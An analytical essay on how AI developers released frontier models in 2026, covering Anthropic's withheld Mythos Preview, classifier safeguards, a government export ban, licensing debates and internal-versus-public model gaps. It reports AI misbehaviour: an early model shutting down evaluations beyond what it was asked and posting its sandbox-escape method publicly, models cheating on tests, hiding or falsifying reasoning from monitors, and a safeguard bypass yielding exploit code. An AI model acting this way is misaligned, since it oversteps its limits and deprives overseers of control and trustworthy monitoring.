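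Outside testers had an early version of the model attack a simulated company network with no active defenders. It succeeded at the task, which they thought would take an expert more than 10 hours. The same version failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly.

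Anthropic's staff had been using early versions since 24 February, and they found that the model occasionally took reckless shortcuts, which the company's tests had missed. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation that other staff were running. In another case, a tester told it to escape from a sealed computer and contact a researcher. It did so, and then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic saw no behaviour this severe in the final version. It admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff, because its automated tests could not reproduce long sessions on networked computers. OpenAI's argument for learning from use applies here too, although nearly all of these users were Anthropic employees.

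### Why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic gave the model's hacking ability as its main reason for not releasing it generally. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic noted in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision. Under that policy, it had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, though with less confidence than for earlier models. Anthropic therefore had no written rule that required it to withhold the model or specified when to stop withholding it.

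Carlini and colleagues expected models like Claude Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compared the models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but now use them to protect important software. The researchers thought attackers could still benefit first if developers released the models carelessly, because an attacker needs only one flaw for which defenders have not written, tested and distributed a fix. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

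### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

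The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report on the results within 90 days. Automated monitors looked for misuse but did not block anything, since defenders need to do some of the same things as attackers.

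Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Finding flaws that fast creates a backlog of repairs. Anthropic waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw to the software's maker before publishing the details, so the period for flaws it reported in early April ran into August.

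### How large the jump was

Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. On that trend, leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, so seven months is a rough estimate of how much time Anthropic could give defenders by restricting the model.

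Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that other outside tests suggested that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security model, was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI said such comparisons could mislead because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and some tests were too easy for both companies' models to show a gap.

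Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools he had already used.

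The review found a clearer advantage in confirming suspected flaws. Mythos Preview can show that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit, which saves people from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that if such a model were widely available, companies would have to patch flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

### One model sold in two forms

In April Anthropic said it hoped eventually to offer models of this class to everyone, once it could block their most dangerous output. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved on from its view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Many of the flaws from April may not have been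 fixed yet, so Anthropic was relying on its safeguards to protect the software that still had them.

Anthropic released a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on the same day. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5 and costs the same, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The two differ in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content. Fable 5's classifiers check each request for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. If they detect any, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For approved users of Mythos 5, some of the classifiers are turned off.

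| Date in 2026 | Public version | Restricted version | Who could use the restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, with biology researchers to follow |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted partners, for example in cybersecurity and life sciences |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research |

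A classifier that catches more dangerous requests also stops more harmless ones. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Someone who slightly tricks the classifiers will usually get answers only to requests in that margin. The company was even more cautious about biology and chemistry, and sent most such questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained in a follow-up post that it later rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier to let more harmless biology questions through.

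Security researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty trying to break these protections. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. AISI made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. The company wanted to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time, so it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. These protections work only under hosted access.

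### The government's part, April to August 2026

The announcement of Mythos Preview alarmed governments, and officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risks. By early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. It also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws.

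Ten days later, on the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been available for three days. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

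The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and it had identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. It found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

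If that is right, the order removed a product but not the ability that worried officials. However, the tests are the accused company's own, and the government has not published its side. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also stopped more ordinary programming requests.

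On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, to share information about serious jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.

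OpenAI complied with a similar demand without being ordered to. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Altman called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted the partners, and PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that it had approved them. If the press accounts are right, officials were in effect deciding customer by customer who could use a new American model. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

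### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has created a licensing system without calling it one. He returned to the argument on the legal site Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who has seen it.

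Conner thinks these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. The government now sets the standards for a model and decides who can have it early and when the public can have it. Companies could in theory refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic, and OpenAI delayed its launch two weeks later. He also thinks a president could abuse this power in secret, for example by approving a company in which his family had invested and holding back its rival, or by giving one party's committee a new model before an election and denying it to the other.

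According to a legal analysis on Just Security, the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute, and courts would quickly block any attempt. But Conner's argument is about practice, and a company may decide that obeying costs less than suing while its product is off the market. China's filing procedure raises a similar difficulty, though China has published its rules and test standards. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the American approach was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS).

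Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power over releases. Conner accepts that it may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to go to court. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. There is fairly strong evidence that a licensing system existed in the summer of 2026, when the government delayed two leading companies' models within two weeks. Without the text of the framework, it is harder to tell how much discretion officials still have.

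### The reasons in 2022 and in 2026

Amodei later said that Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 because it feared starting a race, so ChatGPT's launch removed the reason to wait. In 2026 the company worried about what people could do with Mythos Preview. A rival's release would not make the model safer, but it would reduce the benefit of withholding it.

Anthropic kept quiet about Claude in 2022, but in 2026 it published its strongest results on the day it announced the model. That makes sense as a warning to defenders, but it also shows rivals what is possible, which Anthropic had wanted to avoid. The company seems to have accepted that it could no longer prevent competition. It wrote in April that, given the rate of progress, such abilities would soon spread to others, perhaps including developers who would not release them safely. It wanted important software repaired before then.

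Iterative deployment is meant to avoid large jumps, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases. Anthropic compensated by widening access in steps. Other developers have since done much the same. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 to selected defenders before releasing it to paying customers.

### Marketing, and the defenders left out

Some security experts dismissed the April announcement as marketing, and it did bring Anthropic a great deal of attention in the year it sold shares to the public. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that the model was "a real technical advance" but that the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effect on real attacks. Epoch AI's review supports his view of the model's ability to find flaws and Anthropic's view of its ability to exploit them. Anthropic may also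 have been short of computing power. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to withdraw the model from subscription plans after two weeks until it had more capacity. It has not given this as a reason for restricting Mythos Preview, and a shortage would not explain why it chose security teams as the first users.

A restriction of this kind also lets a private company decide which defenders get the best tools. Most of Anthropic's launch partners were among the largest American technology companies, which already employed many security experts, while companies and governments around the world were asking for access. People outside the programme still benefit when a partner fixes a flaw in Linux or a web browser and they install the update, but a hospital that runs its own old software gains much less. The curl result is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that older models anyone can use will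 find many of the same flaws.

Defenders without special access have also had trouble with Anthropic's models, as Hugging Face's staff did after the July break-in. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for versions that block less. All three of the program's access levels include Mythos 5.1. Smaller security teams can now apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

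## Whether incremental public release became an industry norm

Sam Altman's claim that iterative deployment had "become the industry standard" can mean that most developers now release models early, in small steps and to everyone. It can also mean that developers expect this of each other, and that those who do otherwise are penalized. Philosophers and sociologists usually reserve the word "norm" for the second meaning. Opening an umbrella in the rain is a common practice but not a norm in this sense, because people do it to stay dry and nobody reproaches those who don't.

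OpenAI once tried to change what researchers expected of each other. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* uses 42 interviews with people in AI research, held between 2019 and 2021, to study GPT-2's staged release and the controlled access to GPT-3 as trials of new ways to share risky work. OpenAI's approach looked cautious at the time because researchers normally published what they built, but four years later it looked bold next to Anthropic and Google, which had kept their chatbots to themselves. Incremental public release would count as a norm only if it were both common and expected, with some consequence for breaking it.

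### The developers side by side

The wait in the table runs from when a developer had or announced a model to when it released the model. For developers that publish weights, it runs from the release of the hosted version to the release of the downloadable weights.

| Developer | Wait before release | Form of access | Safety documents | What changed its course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 to 12 months for the first Claude; 63 days from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5 | Hosted, with fewer restrictions for approved organisations | Long system cards and periodic risk reports | ChatGPT's launch, then Mythos Preview's hacking ability |
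| Google | 22 months from announcing LaMDA to opening Bard; 13 days for each Gemini 4 model | Hosted, for selected defenders and then paying users | Twelve weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro; within about a month for Gemini 4 Argon | ChatGPT's launch, then its own models' hacking ability |
| Meta | Ten weeks for Muse Spark 1.2's weights | Hosted for the best model, weights for others | Detailed for Llama 2 and 3, thinner for Llama 4, detailed again for Muse Spark | Llama 4's poor reception, a new AI division, stated safety concerns |
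| Mistral | None known in 2023; about three weeks for Large 4's weights | Weights, with some models hosted only | Little beyond benchmark scores | Customers who wanted models that nobody could cut off |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Weights and a free hosted service | 240 days late for R1; a risk policy in December 2026 | Peer review of the R1 paper, then its own risk policy |
| Alibaba | Five days from preview to general sale of Qwen4-Max | Hosted for the best model, weights for smaller ones | Some test results with Qwen4-Max | No safety reason given |
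| Baidu | Five and a half months for Ernie Bot | Hosted, with some weights since 2025 | Few | China's 2023 rules, then DeepSeek's success |
| xAI | None known | Hosted, with the weights of two old models | Six weeks late for Grok 4, usually quicker since | Critics at other laboratories, regulators and new laws |
| Safe Superintelligence | Two and a half years so far | None | None | Nothing yet, though Sutskever's views have softened |

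Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax publish weights much as DeepSeek does, and ByteDance keeps its best models hosted.

Almost none of the entries in the last column are arguments. Google and Anthropic released their chatbots after ChatGPT had succeeded, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public when the Chinese government allowed it. Baidu's Robin Li and Google's Tulsee Doshi gave OpenAI's reasons for learning from use, but only after their companies had started releasing. OpenAI changed the industry's conduct mainly by launching a popular product. Other companies adopted its reasoning later to explain what they were already doing.

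### Early

Early release is the part of this approach that has most plausibly become common. Waits before release that once lasted a year or more now often last weeks, and Safe Superintelligence is the only developer in the table that has refused to release anything.

Google lost ground to OpenAI by releasing late, and Anthropic probably lost billions of dollars. But hardly anyone thought that either had behaved badly, and many people who worry about AI safety admired Anthropic for waiting. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion while releasing nothing. Developers release early because their rivals do, which is closer to a shared response to competition than to a norm.

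Since 2026, the opposite expectation, that developers should delay public release, has gained ground. The US government asks for up to 30 days with the most capable models before their release, and China's regulators can delay a chatbot for months by sending it back for correction. Google and Anthropic now give defenders a head start. A company that released a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview without giving defenders that time would face much harsher criticism than one that waited a month.

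### Incremental

Developers release models often, but few keep the increase in capability between releases small. Meta went a year without a new model and then launched Muse Spark. Google raised the score of its best model by nine points on one index in four weeks. No developer has promised to limit how much capability increases from one model to the next. DeepSeek comes closest. Its policy requires more checks for a model that is much more capable than those people can already download, but the checks apply only to releasing weights.

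The public has nonetheless seen fairly gradual progress, because so many companies release models. Suppose that four developers each release a much better model once a year, three months apart. Each company's customers get one large jump a year, while someone who always uses the best model available gets four smaller ones. This can happen without any company intending it, but it ends if one company pulls well ahead, whether or not that company believes in iterative deployment.

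Mythos Preview broke the pattern of small steps, by about seven months on Epoch AI's estimate, but Anthropic's critics objected more to the secrecy and the publicity than to the size of the step. In 2024, safety-minded critics of Claude 3 complained that Anthropic had advanced the frontier at all. Neither dispute is evidence of a shared expectation that steps should be small.

### Public

Between 2023 and 2025, public access looked more like a norm than the other two parts did. Anyone with a web browser could use a recent model from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or DeepSeek, often for free. In 2026, the leading American companies began releasing their strongest models first, or only, to people they had chosen.

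Companies also disagree openly about publishing model weights, the most public form of release, so they cannot be holding each other to one standard of public access. In July 2026 a group of them published an open letter on the importance of open-weight models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic did not sign it, and three days later published its own position, in which Amodei warned that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and added that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" (Willison, 2026). Mistral and the Chinese laboratories regard publishing weights as a service to the public, while Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model.

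### What the commitments, codes and laws require

One might expect a norm of incremental release to appear in the commitments companies have signed and the laws governments have passed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu and others promised to publish safety frameworks setting out the thresholds at which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They did not promise to release any models.

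The promises were weakly worded on outside testing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quoted a passage under which companies should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and called the language "quite soft". Companies also faced few consequences for breaking the promises. Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing a framework and faced no penalty beyond some criticism.

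The European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025 goes further. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must assess those risks, write a framework and report to the EU's AI Office. One of the Code's example safeguards is staged access, in which a developer starts with vetted users, admits more people as monitoring results come in, and may hold back the weights at first. No other document of this kind comes as close to iterative deployment, but staged access is one option among several, and the Code presents it as a way to slow a release down. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

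American states have passed disclosure laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* groups it with New York's RAISE Act as a transparency framework. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which has auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A bill in Congress, GAAIA, would also have auditors judge whether the company's measures are adequate, though under the text that Transformer described, companies would not have to act on the auditors' advice.

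These documents require testing, disclosure and, in extreme cases, restraint, but none sets a maximum step between models, a deadline for releasing one, or a right of public access. Most of the duties begin when a model reaches the public, as China's filing duty does, so a developer that keeps a model for its own staff has fewer obligations. California is a partial exception, because large developers there must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state.

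### The transparency scores

Disclosure is therefore the practice with the best written basis, but developers have not been getting better at it. The average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored highest at 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last at 14. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon all finished in the middle.

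Part of the fall comes from changes in the Index. In 2025 the researchers added new questions, on usage data and monitoring for example, and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages don't cover the same companies or subjects. Even so, companies released models faster than ever that year without telling outsiders more about them.

The Index does not measure when companies release models or how large a step each release is. Many of its questions concern how a company built its model. IBM has less to lose by answering them because it does not compete to build the most capable model. The five large American companies could probably raise their scores easily, since their staff already know the answers. Scores in the middle of the table do not seem to harm them, which weakens the case that outsiders penalize companies for withholding information.

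### How one developer's choice reaches the others

Developers also respond to each other through their safety policies. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Under the earlier version, it would not release a model rated above medium risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", and this provision drew the most criticism.

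OpenAI said that before making an adjustment, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, saw the clause as a sign of a race to the bottom and wrote that competitive pressure, rather than safety, governs such decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint. Others praised OpenAI for publishing the update, which it had no duty to do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see it but objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

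The clause has a reasonable basis. If people can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model, strict limits on an equally capable model protect almost nobody and may push honest users towards the careless company. But this holds only if the two models are similarly capable and equally easy to get. The company applying the clause has to judge both conditions, and it would benefit from finding that they are met.

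Other developers have written similar clauses, and together these clauses can spread one company's decision to others. For example, a developer might publish a model that gives real help with cyberattacks and has few safeguards.

1. OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a model of similar ability.
2. Anthropic may argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little to the danger rivals already pose, provided it publishes its reasoning and gets the approvals its policy demands.
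3. A Meta model of the same ability no longer "uniquely" enables the attack, so it is less likely to count as critical.
4. If the first developer published the weights, DeepSeek's baseline rises, and its next model needs fewer checks.

At each step the company can truthfully say that it is adding little. By the end, several companies may be offering the ability with weaker safeguards than any of them would have accepted alone. The last step is also permanent, because the first developer can't withdraw its weights after publishing them.

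The clauses could in principle also spread caution, because Anthropic promises to delay a model when all its comparable rivals are careful. But keeping that promise requires evidence about every competitor, while one careless release is enough to trigger the clauses that loosen safeguards. The developer with the weakest policy therefore influences the others more than the developer with the strongest does.

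Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, pointed out another way companies can avoid these policies. In the same week as the update, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Bogen said that models were appearing "well before or entirely without" the documents companies had promised, and that voluntary commitments "only go so far".

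### The gap between internal and public models

Iterative deployment is supposed to keep the public close behind the laboratories, but it can't if the models that only a company's staff can use are much better than the released ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that most safety policies overlook the danger from unreleased models. Thieves could steal a model before its release, or its developer could use it carelessly, so a test just before public release comes too late for some of the risk.

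Outsiders had almost no figures on internal models until November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

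They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on an earlier Anthropic model, describes Epoch AI's index as a single score that combines many benchmarks. A simple average would be misleading, because companies run different tests and an easy test can't distinguish between models that all pass it. The index instead uses all the results together to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests and still separate them after they all pass the easier ones. Anthropic calculates its version partly from private benchmarks, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ones.

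METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

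In a LessWrong post that month, *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton used a chart from the METR assessment to estimate the gap between internal and public models. Brinton compared Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026, and got an average difference of about 5 AECI points.

In an invented example, a company's staff get a model scoring 160 while the public has one scoring 150. The gap is 10 points for 30 days, until the company releases a model scoring 158, and then 2 points for the next 50 days. The average gap is (30 × 10 + 50 × 2) / 80, or 5 points, even though the public was 10 points behind for the first 30 days.

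Brinton's figure rises to 5.4 after allowing for the weeks in June when the US government's order took Fable 5 off the market, and falls to 4.5 with another way of counting. The estimate is rough, covers one company over seven months, and comes from a chart that outsiders can't check against the underlying data. It probably slightly understates the gap, because the chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, and smaller teams may have had it earlier.

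Five points also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months, because models that improve twice as fast gain five points in half the time. It matters more for the public that the same release delay leaves them further behind when progress speeds up. If a company always takes three months to release a model, and progress speeds up by a factor of 1.9, the public falls behind by nearly six months of progress at the old pace. Staff had early versions of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and the public got Fable 5, the first comparable model, 105 days later.

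Outsiders may face a larger gap than the scores suggest. *Model access for third parties*, a post on the causes of unequal access, ranks models that a company never releases as the top concern, followed by delays before release and then safeguards. When safeguards send a biologist's questions to a weaker model, the biologist has less access than the index records for the public. However, companies often release a model to the public only because it has such safeguards.

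METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could "accelerate other AI developers". It gave much the same reason in 2023 for not publishing research that makes models more capable. The reason is fair, but the redactions mean the public must take much of the assessment on trust. METR had agreed in advance that it could disclose whether redactions affected its findings, and it did so.

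METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argued for assessing companies at regular intervals instead of assessing each model when it is released to the public. Regular assessments would cover the months in which only employees have a model. They would also remove a company's incentive to delay release in order to delay outside scrutiny.

### Staff who doubt that some models can be released

The gap between unreleased and public models may widen for reasons other than speed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in late November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to stop releasing frontier models publicly and use them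 only internally, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

Two technical problems led to this. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on those tests, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out before acting, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a misleading version of it. If monitoring fails, the developer can't be confident about what a model will do when millions of people use it.

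The sources were anonymous, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But public evidence supports part of their account. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Brinton's average of five points is not enough to judge the phrase "far more powerful", because it covers only Anthropic and stops in September.

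An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that the company had delayed the main training of one recent model to improve security. People had cited Anthropic's withholding of a model in 2022, and again with Mythos Preview, as evidence of its caution. The company now accepts that withholding a model protects the public from misuse but does little about what the model might do on the company's own servers.

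Dwarkesh Patel, who had pressed Sutskever on the same subject a year earlier, drew a stronger conclusion. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) starts from Amodei's proposal for a law that would make a company wait, for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have the model for at least 90 days of that wait. The company could take its time over safeguards, and could train the public version to refuse advanced AI research.

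Patel expects companies otherwise to release less and less. A public launch takes work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building classifiers and interfaces, doing legal checks and training models to make slide decks. Each release may also anger people who fear for their jobs and invite government action. The reward for building superintelligence first may eventually far exceed the income from selling today's models. If Patel is right, companies released models early and publicly because selling them was, for a time, the best way to pay for the next one.

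*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) restates the argument as a comparison of risks. Using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it to the public, so a company should take the smaller risk first, and a company that can't justify the smaller risk shouldn't take the larger one. This is convincing where the worry is monitoring, because a company that can't spot a model misbehaving for customers is unlikely to spot it misbehaving in a data centre. It is less convincing for misuse. A model might follow its developer's wishes perfectly and still be dangerous in public, because some members of the public, unlike most employees, want to make weapons and can trick it into helping. Public release therefore has safety problems that internal use mostly lacks, contrary to Patel's claim that its problems are simply a smaller set of those of internal use.

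Another proposal, in the LessWrong post *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, is to give the safety teams of rival laboratories, and perhaps trusted investigators such as METR, access to internal models. The post argues that staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found the faults in the OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Such access would preserve the learning that iterative deployment promises without a public release. It would also show rivals the capabilities they have to beat, which may be why no company has volunteered.

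### The calls for pacing

On 28 July 2026, twelve days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

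The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, whose company has released nothing. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Anthropic had called for an option to pause the previous month. So by the end of July, the two companies that had disagreed about releasing chatbots in 2022 were publicly asking for the same thing.

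Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains why the signatories turned to a government. They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" stops any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Amodei compared his 2022 decision to the same prisoner's dilemma. An outside authority could change the payoffs by making every laboratory stop at once. Investors have also put enormous sums into AI, and many American officials fear that China would gain from a pause.

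The letter is strong evidence that expectations had changed, but otherwise weak evidence of a new norm. Support from so many employees and two leading companies would have been hard to imagine in 2023, when Musk and others asked for a six-month pause and the laboratories carried on. But the companies gave up nothing by signing, and none of them promised to do anything by a particular date. The signatories were also concerned with how fast companies build models and said little about how they release them, so companies could follow their advice and release models to the public often or almost never.

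In *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted company policies such as the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to grow into mandatory standards for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

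Two parts of Pachocki's essay are hard to reconcile with the doctrine OpenAI set out in 2025. The company had argued that progress is continuous, so lessons from one model carry over to the next. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones, with models increasingly driving their own development, and he describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. His standards would also require a developer to get permission to continue training, whereas under iterative deployment a developer checks a model mainly when deciding whether to release it and learns the rest from users.

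Pachocki does see a case for moving quickly, because defenders will need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect computer systems and stop other AI agents that go wrong. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this argument circular because it offers more powerful AI as the remedy for dangerous AI, and noted that Pachocki recommends slowing down in the same essay. Pachocki answers that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", but this leaves open who decides when it has become one.

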